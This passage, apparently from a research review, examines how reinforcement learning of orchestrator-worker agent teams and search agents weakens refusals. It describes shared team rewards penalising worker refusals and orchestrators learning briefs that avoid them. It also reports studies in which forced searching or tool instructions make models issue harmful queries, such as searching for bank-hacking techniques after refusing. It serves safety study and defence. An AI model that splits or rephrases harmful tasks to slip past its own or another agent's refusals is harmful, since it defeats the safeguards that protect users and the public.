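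The accuracy differences are small. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a score near 72% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 0.6-point gap between orchestrator-only training and joint training with shared credit is well within sampling error. LEAD-RL's 3.1-point lead over orchestrator-only training is better evidence of a real difference. However, Wu and colleagues report only one run of each method, and the LEAD-RL run lasted for 60 recorded updates, compared with 35 and 34 for the others.

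Most of the improvement came before LEAD-RL. The same model scored 58.0% in the swarm before any of this training. Supervised training on examples appears to have raised that to 72.5%, and LEAD-RL added 1 point. The "frozen" workers in this comparison had therefore also been through the supervised stage, so any effect of that stage on their refusals would already be present in all four rows.

The reduction in work is larger, with LEAD-RL needing 42% fewer critical steps per question than orchestrator-only training, even though training didn't reward shorter runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator has fewer mistakes to check and correct when reports are more reliable, but they didn't test this.

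### How much performance does freezing cost?

Hong and colleagues provide the other direct comparison. They first trained their system on easy questions, mainly to teach it the answer format. From that checkpoint, they ran two versions of a second stage on harder questions, one training both the orchestrator and the worker and the other training only the orchestrator. Joint training did better on all three benchmarks (GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA) throughout the second stage. Training only the orchestrator still earned higher rewards than training a single agent.

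The results appear as curves, and the size of the gaps is not stated. The two systems also differ in more than whether the worker learns. The co-trained worker gets feedback from a judge on each subtask, which the frozen system has no use for, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information.

Both comparisons come from teams at the Chinese company Ant Group that were proposing new methods of joint training. In both, joint training with some individual credit for the workers beat freezing them. This doesn't show that joint training is better in general, since the version with shared credit in Wu and colleagues' experiment was no clear improvement. For a developer who wants to keep the workers frozen for safety reasons, the loss in accuracy looks modest, perhaps a few points, and the longer runs may matter more.

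Two related experiments address different questions. Xu and colleagues tested all four combinations of their trained model and the original model as orchestrator and workers. The system did best with the trained model in both roles. Using it in either role alone improved item F1 by a similar amount. On stricter measures, such as getting whole table rows right, trained workers with the original orchestrator did better than original workers with the trained orchestrator.

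A trained orchestrator with the original workers resembles a system trained with frozen workers, but the orchestrator's training was different. It practised with workers that were improving alongside it, so it never learned to write briefs for the original ones, as an orchestrator trained with PARL would have. It also learned from the workers' transcripts, because the two roles shared weights during training. Lack of practice with the original workers could make this combination worse than a system trained with frozen workers, while the extra experience of searching could make it better. The test shows that training improved the model in both roles, but not what would have happened if the workers had stayed frozen.

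A developer could co-train a system and then deploy the new orchestrator with the original workers. The system would keep part of the gain from co-training, and the workers would have their original weights. Whether they would still refuse harmful tasks in practice would depend on the briefs they received.

Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of swap in their Plan-Path task, where two agents find a route across a ten-by-ten grid. One agent writes and runs code to find a path, and the other checks the result and gives the moves. After training as separate models, they solved 96.0% of the puzzles. When the researchers swapped the models, so that each received the other's prompts, the score fell to 6.0%, barely above the 5.0% of an untrained single agent.

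This result shows how specialised a model can become when it trains in only one role. It isn't a test of freezing either, because both models had been trained. On the same task, the agents also benefited from training together. When the researchers trained each agent alone and then combined them, the pair solved only 16.0%.

If a co-trained worker behaves this differently under another role's prompts, safety tests that use ordinary chat prompts may not show what it refuses when it is working. Developers would need to test it with the system prompt, tools and kinds of brief it will have in the real system. Zhao and colleagues measured only task success, so it is uncertain whether refusals depend on the role as strongly as skill does.

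### One refusal under three kinds of training

To see how the choice of training could affect a worker's refusals, suppose a system makes four attempts at a task and the final rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

In one of the successful attempts, a worker ran a search that it would normally have declined because of its safety training, and the results helped answer the question. In one of the failures, a worker refused its subtask and the final answer was incomplete. The table shows the advantage each worker would get for what it wrote.

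| Worker's behaviour | Frozen workers | Joint, shared credit | LEAD-RL's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the search, and the team succeeded | No update | +1 | +1 |
| Refused, and the team failed | No update | −1 | −1 |

With shared credit, the worker becomes more likely to run such searches and less likely to refuse. LEAD-RL's gate doesn't change this, because it is based on how useful a report is. The judge would probably label the search report helpful because it contains relevant evidence, so the report would keep its positive advantage. The refusal contains no research and would probably be labeled neutral, which would leave its negative advantage in place. LEAD-RL automatically treats a missing report as neutral.

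These values don't include LEAD-RL's smaller weight for workers. With one credited worker in each rollout, the actual advantages would be +0.4 and −0.4 early in training and half that later. Training would still discourage the refusal, but less strongly. If a worker declined only part of a subtask and reported something useful on the rest, the judge might label the report helpful, and the gate would then block the negative advantage.

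LEAD-RL has another feature that could discourage refusals. Before a report reaches the orchestrator, the model checks whether the report covers the brief and supports its claims. If the check fails, the worker gets feedback and continues. A refusal would probably fail the check, so the worker might face the same request again. If it complied the second time and the team succeeded, training would reinforce a transcript that ends in compliance.

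M-GRPO could penalise the refusal more heavily than an ordinary failure. If each rollout has one worker, every reply has a valid format, and the judge gives full marks for a competent search and none for a refusal, the workers in the two successes score 1.0. In the failures, the worker that searched competently scores 0.6 and the one that refused scores 0.1. The advantages are then about +0.88 for each success, −0.20 for the competent search and −1.55 for the refusal. The competent search is penalised much less than the refusal because the judge's score gives it credit even though the team failed.

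Only freezing leaves the worker's weights unchanged. But the orchestrator gets the same +1 and −1 rewards in all of these arrangements, so even with a frozen worker it has the incentive described earlier to write briefs that avoid refusals.

The example shows the direction of an update but not how often such an update would happen. Refusals are rare on ordinary research tasks, and the systems in this section trained mostly on factual questions, mathematics, code and puzzles, which give a worker little reason to refuse. If no worker refuses during training, there are no refusals for a negative advantage to make less likely. Training on harmless tasks still changes the weights, and reinforcement learning for search can weaken refusals anyway, as the next section describes.

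### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The methods above come from published research, mostly on small or medium-sized models. Much less is public about how the largest American laboratories train their models to work together. Zhang reviewed the public material up to May 4, 2026. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command centre for software agents working in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Code has built-in workers and lets users define their own. Anthropic has also described sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler together. According to Zhang, these documents explain how the systems run but not whether either company uses reinforcement learning to train the coordination. Moonshot's Kimi was the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator.

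In an internal evaluation of the research system described earlier, Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. The orchestrator and workers were different models, so they didn't share weights. But the comparison measures the benefit of using a team, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic trained the models together.

In a later project, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier, Anthropic ran a team of agents through software based on Claude Code. The agents wrote about six billion tokens in a little under two weeks. Anthropic describes the model as a general-purpose internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That suggests the company didn't build a special model for the proof. The model could still have practised delegating, or working from another model's briefs, during its training.

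Outsiders can't tell from the published descriptions of these products whether a worker was trained on a team reward, which could have weakened its refusals. They can still test the finished worker by giving it harmful briefs like those an orchestrator might write and checking which ones it refuses.

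## How reinforcement learning for search weakens refusals

None of the teams in the previous section checked whether their co-trained workers still refused harmful requests. The closest measurement comes from models trained to search without an orchestrator. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang and colleagues (2026) took chat models that already refused harmful requests, trained them to answer factual questions with a search engine, and tested their safety before and after. A model that gets a question, searches, reads the results and answers does much the same job as a worker in a research system, and it learns from a similar reward.

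### Training on harmless questions

The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion. The training questions were harmless factual questions from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In one example of this kind, the question is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. The trained model searches for the politician, learns that the party is Mexican, and then searches for the election result.

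The reward depended mostly on the answer. A correct answer in the required format scored 1, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored 0.8. A wrong answer in the required format scored 0.3 if the search had turned up a passage containing the right answer, and 0.2 if it hadn't. The required format included a search before the answer, so searching also raised the reward a little.

A response with no answer and the wrong format, such as a plain refusal, scored 0. But the training questions were harmless, so the models had little reason to refuse them, and any damage to their safety had to come mainly from what they learned about searching.

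Yang and colleagues trained some models with PPO and others with GRPO. They excluded retrieved passages from the update and set the KL coefficient to 0.001, the same weak penalty used for the small search agents described earlier.

### How they scored safety

Yang and colleagues tested safety with hundreds of one-sentence harmful requests from public benchmarks, such as a request for instructions on laundering money. They scored the results with Prometheus, an open language model built for judging other models' output, from 1 to 5 on three scales. The refusal scale runs from a full answer with no warnings to a complete refusal. Answer safety measures how much harmful content the response contains. Search safety measures how likely each search query is to turn up information that would help someone do harm.

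The refusal score is the average rating, converted from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 100, so a rating of 4 becomes 75. A score of 92.5 means that the average rating was 4.7 out of 5, not that the model refused 92.5% of the requests.

To check the judge, two people rated the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen's responses to 100 of the requests, including 176 search queries. The correlation between their ratings and the judge's was at least 0.82 on each scale, and at least 82% of the ratings were within one point of each other. Where they differed, the people tended to be stricter. For example, they gave the answers an average safety score of 70, compared with the judge's 75.

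Yang and colleagues traced the difference to two errors by the judge. It sometimes missed harmful content in neutral wording, and it sometimes mistook a model's decision to refine its query and search again for a refusal. The second error is a bigger problem for this study because it makes only models that search look safer, so it could hide some of the harm that search training does.

### Asked plainly, the trained models still refuse

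When Yang and colleagues put the harmful requests to the trained models plainly, the refusal scores barely differed from those of the original models. With a local collection of documents to search, training raised Qwen's score from 91.8 to 92.5 and Llama's from 96.2 to 97.1. With live web search, Qwen's score fell from 95.8 to 91.1, and Llama's fell by less than 2 points.

The trained models often followed a refusal with a harmless search. When asked how to abuse a child, for example, Qwen declined, offered information on preventing abuse, and searched for that. But when asked how to hack into a bank's website, it declined and offered to discuss security testing, then searched for common techniques for hacking such sites.

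Qwen's queries had an average safety score of 72.3. Llama's averaged 41.3, or about 2.7 out of 5, although its refusal score was higher than Qwen's. Search safety covers only the queries a model makes, so Llama's low score means that when it did search, the query was often harmful, even if its written response was a refusal. The score doesn't mean that Llama searched in response to most harmful requests.

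The refusals that survived came from the models' earlier safety training. Yang and colleagues also ran search training on versions of the two models that had only been pretrained, and these scored just 38.5 (Qwen) and 31.0 (Llama) on refusal.

### Made to search before answering

When Yang and colleagues made the trained models search before answering, refusal scores fell in relative terms by up to 23.8% (Llama, from 97.1 to 74.0), answer safety by up to 31.8% (Qwen, from 91.0 to 62.1) and search safety by up to 69.6% (Llama, from 37.5 to 11.4). These figures are from the revised paper. The abstract for the ICML conference gives larger maximum losses of 41.2%, 66.6% and 82.4%.

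One harmful query often led to more. In the bank example, Qwen's first query repeated the request almost word for word. The results mentioned a type of attack without much detail, so the model ran narrower searches on that attack and built its answer from what it found.

Larger models had the same weakness. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO and live web search. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal score fell from 96.0 to 80.8, and its search safety score from 51.0 to 31.5, when it was made to search before answering. The 14-billion-parameter model scored only 22.8 on search safety even when asked plainly, and 8.8 when made to search first.

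Each of these losses is a difference between the same trained model's results under two conditions. To tell how much of the loss comes from training, we also need to know how the original models behave when made to search before answering. Yang and colleagues report this alongside their remedy, and it considerably changes how much of the loss we can attribute to training. The table combines the results for the two smaller models.

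| Model and condition | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original, asked plainly | 91.8 | 92.5 | no score |
| Qwen 7B, trained, asked plainly | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, original, made to search before answering | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained, made to search before answering | 74.9 | 70.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3B, original, asked plainly | 96.2 | 96.9 | no score |
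| Llama 3B, trained, asked plainly | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, original, made to search before answering | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, trained, made to search before answering | 80.4 | 78.3 | 16.7 |

Most of the fall in refusal also occurs in the original models when they are made to search before answering, so it comes from the forced search and not from the training. Under that condition, training made almost no difference to refusal, but it lowered search safety by about 7 points for Qwen and 6 for Llama.

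This comparison is rough because the trained models' scores are averages over four versions of the test with local search, while the original models' scores come from a separate experiment that may have used a different mix. The table also combines the two training methods, although GRPO did more damage than PPO. Still, Yang and colleagues report that trained models made significantly more harmful queries than the original models under this condition, and that the damage appeared after as few as 50 training steps. The evidence that search training makes queries more harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes written refusals rarer.

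That distinction matters for a worker because, in the research systems described earlier, the user never sees the worker's written refusal, but the worker's queries determine what information enters the system.

### Why the queries become more harmful

Yang and colleagues think the reward favours queries that closely follow the wording of the request. Copying the important words of a factual question into the search box is a good way to find the answer, and the reward is the same whatever those words are. A model that learns this habit on harmless questions can apply it to a harmful one.

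Normally the model refuses, suggests something safer, and bases its search query on that suggestion. When it has to search before answering, it has no suggestion to work from, so the query follows the request. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the request and the first query were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. For the trained Qwen, similarity rose from 0.62 when the model was asked plainly to 0.86 when it was made to search before answering. For Llama, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

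The search results then make the problem worse. They become part of the model's context, and the model has learned to base its answers on them and to keep searching when they aren't good enough, which helps on ordinary questions.

It is less clear why GRPO did more damage than PPO, because the runs differed in more than the algorithm. The GRPO runs allowed up to four rounds of searching, while the PPO runs allowed only two, and the learning rates also differed. More practice at repeated searching could explain some of the gap, so I wouldn't be surprised if a better-matched comparison narrowed it.

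Yang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. At each point in a text, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in this space that corresponds to a property of the text. To find one for harmful searching, Yang and colleagues recorded the original Qwen's state as it began a query. The direction was the difference between its average state when it was made to search before answering and its average state when it was asked plainly.

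They then tested whether this direction affects what the model searches for. They gave the original Qwen model 271 harmful requests, which led to 267 queries, and pushed its internal state towards the safe end as it wrote. The number of queries rated safe rose from 78 to 158. Many of the new queries asked about the legal consequences or ethical implications of the harmful act instead of how to carry it out. A smaller push the other way reduced safe queries from 78 to 67.

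A different direction, almost unrelated to the first, controls refusal. Pushing Qwen along it also raised the search safety score, but mostly because the model wrote refusals as search queries. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model represents whether to refuse separately from what to search for. This would explain how training could change a model's searches and leave its refusals nearly intact.

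During training, the models' states at the start of a query moved steadily towards the harmful end of the direction. The direction was already present in the original model, so training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. The pushing experiments show that the direction can change queries, and the remedy further tests whether it matters during training.

### A penalty on the internal change

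The remedy subtracts something from the reward when the model's state leans towards the harmful end as it begins a search:

r = r_task − λ max(0, p)

Here r_task is the reward for the answer, and p is the cosine of the angle between the model's state and the harmful direction. It is positive when the state points partly in that direction and 1 when the two line up exactly. Yang and colleagues set λ to 16, so even a small positive p greatly reduces the reward. If p is 0.05, the penalty is 0.8, and the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.2.

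The value of p is calculated by running each attempt through a frozen copy of the original model, stopping at the marker that opens a query. The model in training can't avoid the penalty by changing its internal states, because the calculation doesn't use them. It has to write something different before it searches, or search less.

The method needs no harmful questions in the training data, though finding the direction does require some harmful requests. The main ongoing burden is computation, because developers have to keep the frozen copy in memory and run every attempt through it. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary questions didn't drop.

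After 200 training steps with the penalty, both models were roughly as safe as the originals when made to search before answering. Qwen scored 74.0 on refusal, 74.3 on answer safety and 39.7 on search safety, compared with 75.3, 74.8 and 37.0 for the original. Llama scored 82.3 on answer safety and 24.8 on search safety, above the original's 78.1 and 22.5, but its refusal score of 74.8 was still below the original's 79.2.

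The original models were already unsafe under this condition, so returning to their level of safety is a modest goal. A search safety score of 39.7 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5. The penalty can prevent training from making the models less safe, but it doesn't fix the weakness they started with.

In the first 25 steps, about 65% of the states recorded at the start of a search leaned towards the harmful end, although all the training questions were harmless. By step 50, fewer than 1% of the queries incurred a penalty. The early figure implies that the direction can't be measuring harm alone. The direction may partly reflect something broader, such as searching for exactly what the user asked without reconsidering it. The penalty could still work in that case, but it might also discourage useful direct searches. A test on sensitive but legitimate questions, such as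 a nurse's question about overdoses, would help to settle this.

Yang and colleagues also tried a version that adds harmful requests to the training data. These requests have no correct answer in the data, so r_task is always 0 for them and the reward depends only on the state at the start of the search. In this version, a state that leans towards the safe end earns a bonus. This version also restored search safety to its original level.

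### What an ordinary refusal test misses

A developer who checked only the trained Llama's refusal score on plain harmful requests could miss the harm done by training. That score rises from 96.2 to 97.1, but the model sometimes produces harmful queries alongside its refusals, and all three scores fall when it has to search before answering.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar gap without any search training. They gave the same two original models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, a tool that fetches a web page. Qwen called it on 69.6% of harmful requests and Llama on 64.2%. In 43.2% of Qwen's calls and 23.7% of Llama's, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states towards written refusal, Qwen became 11.9 points more likely to call the tool than under a random push of the same size. The effect varied a lot between models, and one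 made far fewer calls, but Qwen's result fits the idea that refusing and searching are partly separate.

Gupta and colleagues found that when a model refused a harmful request in chat, a matching request with tools available led to an unsafe tool call 10% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. The 52% came from Qwen3-14B, which refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, almost the highest rate of the five models.

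Tests of a search-trained model should therefore record its queries as well as its replies, and should include cases where it is made to search before answering. The original model should be tested under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a developer could blame training for a weakness the original model already had, or fail to notice that training made an existing weakness worse.

### Small models without production safeguards

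The models in Yang and colleagues' study are small and date from 2024. The results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but they don't show how a current frontier model would behave. The harmful requests are also short and explicit. An agent given a long task with a harmful purpose might search more, or might have more chances to notice the purpose and stop.

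The automated judge adds some uncertainty, though the human check suggests that its scores slightly overstate the models' safety. A change in how the judge scores responses could explain at least part of a 6- or 7-point difference between two sets of queries, but falls of 20 points or more are harder to explain that way.

The most important limit is that, apart from the weak KL penalty, nothing in the reward or the data protected these models' safety training while they learned to search. Companies that sell search agents can do more. According to OpenAI's *deep research*, a safety page for the search agent it launched in February 2025, the training included safety data from an earlier model and new safety data for browsing. OpenAI's *deep research system card* also lists a blocklist and output classifiers (separate models that check the text) among the protections against disallowed content.

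Yang and colleagues didn't test protections like these, so their results show what search training does when developers leave safety out. The results are still relevant to co-training because the published methods in the previous section also leave safety out.

### A worker whose brief tells it to search

A research brief asks a worker to find something out, so the worker will probably search before it writes anything that could serve as a refusal. Workers in research systems may therefore often be close to the condition in which Yang and colleagues saw the losses, though this is an inference, since the study didn't test workers or briefs.

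Experiments on other models give this some support. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares how eight open models respond to the same harmful requests as the instructions change. Telling a model in general terms that it is an agent made little difference. Showing it the relevant tools lowered refusals by 8.5 to 54.5 percentage points, even when the model was told to reply in words. Explicitly instructing it to make the tool call brought the total drop to between 15.5 and 84.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in ordinary conversation and 9.6% under that instruction.

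Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a weaker effect when they tested six frontier models in February 2026. They added an instruction to call the relevant tools before responding, which is close to what a research brief might contain. The share of harmful requests that led to no forbidden tool call fell in five of the six models, for example from 31% to 16% in GPT-5.2. In Kimi K2.5, the model behind the swarm described earlier, it fell from 30% to 25%, which could be chance given the number of comparisons. In DeepSeek V3.2 it rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model made fewer tool calls of any kind.

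Gupta and colleagues found more mixed results. Compared with a neutral prompt, a system prompt that encouraged tool use made unsafe calls more common in two of their five models and less common in the other three. Telling a model to use tools therefore does not always weaken its safety behaviour, and developers would have to test the particular model they use as a worker.

Instructions can also reduce forbidden tool calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira told the six models to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, the share of requests with no forbidden call rose in all of them, including from 30% to 64% in Kimi K2.5. In Kimi's swarm, though, a worker may get this instruction only if the orchestrator passes it on.

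The models in Yang and colleagues' test saw the whole harmful request. A worker in a real system may get a brief containing only one harmless-looking part of it. This could make the problem worse, because even a model with strong refusals might find nothing to refuse. But many workers can reason before they search, which gives them a chance to notice a harmful purpose if the brief reveals it.

Freezing a worker wouldn't remove the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in the original models before any search training. To measure how much search training has added to it, a developer could test the worker's checkpoints from before and after that training on the same harmful requests, written once as plain questions and once as briefs that tell the worker to search.

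## Evidence from other kinds of agent training, for and against

The safety losses that Yang and colleagues measured came from one kind of training, reinforcement learning for search, applied to small models with almost nothing to protect their refusals. Developers also train agents to imitate successful runs, or reward them for code that passes its tests. Studies of these other methods reach different conclusions about how they affect safety, partly because the studies use different training setups and different definitions of unsafe behavior.

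### Imitating harmless agent runs

Concern that harmless training data can weaken safety training began with chat models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. According to the summary in Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), a few adversarial examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and harmless examples also weakened it, though less.

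Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, looked for the same effect in agents. They trained models with supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples of web navigation or of writing code to complete tasks. They then gave the models harmful tasks and counted how many each model completed and how many it refused. The web test, WebDojo, had 63 harmful tasks, and the code test, RedCode-Exec, covered dangerous operations on a computer.

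| Model and test | Harmful tasks completed, before and after (%) | Harmful tasks refused, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
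| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but lost refusals explain only part of the increase. The original Qwen refused 2 of the 63 harmful web tasks and completed 9. It did not refuse the other 52 but failed to complete them. After training it completed 36 and refused 8, so it completed more harmful tasks mainly because it had become better at web tasks. Llama is a clearer case of lost safety training, since its refusals on the same test fell from 20 to 5.

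A developer who counts only the harmful tasks a worker completes could therefore mistake an incompetent worker for a safe one. That worker would become dangerous as soon as any training improved its skills, even if the training did not change how rarely it refused.

### PING and the first words of a response

Hahm and colleagues noticed that refusals depend heavily on how a response begins. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on the web test started with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to opening words that start the task. When the researchers forced each response to start with "I can't", the fine-tuned Llama refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

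Their remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that does less damage. A capable language model proposes five candidate openings, and PING scores each one on a small set of harmless and harmful tasks. The best candidates guide the next round of proposals. After 20 rounds, PING keeps the opening with the highest combined score for completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones.

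PING raised the refusal rate by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points. The position of the added text matters. On the Llama web agent, optimised text at the start of the model's response produced refusals on 79.4% of harmful tasks, compared with 14.3% for optimised text at the end of the user's prompt. Hahm and colleagues had to put the text in the prompt for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, because outsiders can't write the start of those models' responses, but it still raised their refusal rates considerably.

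PING works without retraining, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of the model's ability to recognise harm in place. Measurements of the fine-tuned Llama's internal state support this. The state still changed in response to phrases such as "hacking tools", and shifting it along a direction associated with harmful requests raised refusals on the web test from 0% to 95.9%.

A developer could add such an opening to a worker's responses whether the worker was frozen or co-trained. If the orchestrator had no control over how the worker's response begins, it couldn't remove the opening by rewriting the brief. But PING can only help a worker refuse a task it can recognise as harmful, and a brief may not reveal the task's purpose.

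### Deliberately harmful training data

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) also used supervised fine-tuning, but with harmful examples. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. An automated judge then scored its responses to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, where higher means more misaligned. The researchers kept the worst of three responses to each question.

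The score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions about ordinary photographs and reached 41.2 on text-only questions. A version with far fewer trained parameters scored 39.1 on images but 1.2 on text, so a developer who tested it only with text would have missed nearly all the damage.

Gulati and Raval also report an image score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. They report the same score and margin of error for the smallest set of trained parameters, so one of the two results may be a mistake. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

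Despite its title, the study tests single answers without tools, and its data was deliberately harmful. It therefore provides little evidence about harmless agent training. It is more relevant to the risk, described earlier, of training the next model on rollouts where workers complied with harmful subtasks.

### Why reinforcement learning may do less damage

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on harmless mathematics or code problems, with rewards based on software checks of their answers. To test safety, they gave the models five sets of harmful requests and used a classifier to decide whether each answer was harmful.

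The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points across all the models and tests after reinforcement learning. It rose by 24.8 points in two models that other teams had trained by supervised fine-tuning on mathematics.

But the average includes models that had little safety training to lose. In the largest test, which has 1,000 requests, one mathematics model gave harmful answers to 62.6% of them before reinforcement learning and to 52.6% or 38.0% afterwards, depending on the training run. The instruction-tuned models, which are more like the ones developers would use as workers, had less reassuring results on the same test.

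| Model | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 14.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on code | 14.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 9.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 27.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 50.3 |

The 5.8-point rise in the 32-billion-parameter model is almost four times its standard error, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. The smaller model's 2.8-point rise on mathematics could be chance. These models changed little on the other four tests, which have 40 to 178 requests each. Reinforcement learning clearly did less damage here than supervised fine-tuning, but the claim that it did none doesn't hold for the larger model.

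Even the comparison with supervised fine-tuning is imperfect, because other teams trained the supervised models on different data. Cho and colleagues also stopped their own training early, so their models may simply have changed less.

They offer a theory of why safety should survive. It treats each response as following one of several paths, such as refusing or attempting an answer. Each path r has a fixed chance of success, g, and a fixed chance of being safe, s. If training with a KL penalty of strength β reaches the best possible result, the new probability of a path is

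p*(r) = p_ref(r) exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where p_ref is its probability in the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected safety rate then changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

with both quantities computed over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

This is plausible for a mathematics problem, but not for a task on which the model loses reward by refusing. Suppose a model refuses such a request 90% of the time, which is safe and scores 0, and complies 10% of the time, which is unsafe and scores 1. With β at 0.5, the formula reduces refusals to about 55%. With β at 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, refusals practically disappear. So the theory that explains why mathematics training is fairly safe also predicts a loss of safety when a worker gets more reward for complying.

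The theory also leaves out the most likely way for training on harmless data to weaken a model's safety. It describes only how responses to the training requests change, and a harmless dataset contains no harmful requests. But a real model uses the same weights for every request, so training on mathematics can also change its answers to harmful requests that weren't in the dataset.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a more general reason to expect less damage. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO without a KL penalty. Among copies with similar scores on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept almost the same scores on six older tests, while the supervised ones lost much more.

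In the experiments, forgetting depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier, which allowed more precise measurement.

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does because it is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own attempts. It can make a response more common only if the model already produces it sometimes, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards text it would almost never have written. The algorithm itself doesn't provide this protection, though. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning, the resulting model forgot no more than one trained with reinforcement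 learning.

This suggests that a worker may suffer less damage from imitating its own successful rollouts than from imitating another model's. However, the older tests covered skills such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and a model could keep all those skills while becoming less willing to refuse.

### When caution survives and when it gives way

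Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether the on-policy argument holds for safety. They trained 11 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users who sought life coaching, general advice or answers about politics. Half the users rewarded bad behaviour, such as encouraging them to start smoking to stay thin. The training supplied no harmful answers to imitate, but it could reward the models for producing them.

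On-policy training preserved some of the models' initial caution, but off-policy training, which uses data outside a model's usual responses, bypassed it. The GRPO runs compared five replies to the same message. If a model almost never encourages a user to smoke, such a reply will rarely appear among the five, so training has little chance to reinforce it.

This protection is limited. In the life-coaching task, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 resisted for the first half of training, then became sharply more harmful and ended up worse than the two smaller versions. Once harmful replies appear and receive more reward, each update makes them more common, so the next batch contains more of them to learn from.

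Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the life-coaching task (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in the general-advice task (+0.81). The researchers traced this reversal to features of the tasks, such as whether the model was playing a therapist and how openly users revealed what they wanted. Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would behave harmfully. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger worker, or one that refuses reliably in chat, will resist a bad reward.

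*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that on-policy training on harmless data can make a model less safe. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model practises on questions without known answers and earns a reward when it agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Mixing harmless instruction-following prompts in with these questions made instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, comply with more harmful requests. The paper's explanation is that training strengthened the models' general habit of following instructions.

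This makes me doubt that Cho and colleagues' results extend to agents. A mathematics reward mostly trains a model to reason correctly, but an agent also has to do what the user or the orchestrator asks. If learning to follow instructions weakens refusals, training on ordinary agent tasks could be riskier than training on mathematics, even when the tasks are just as harmless.

### Answers in words and actions with tools

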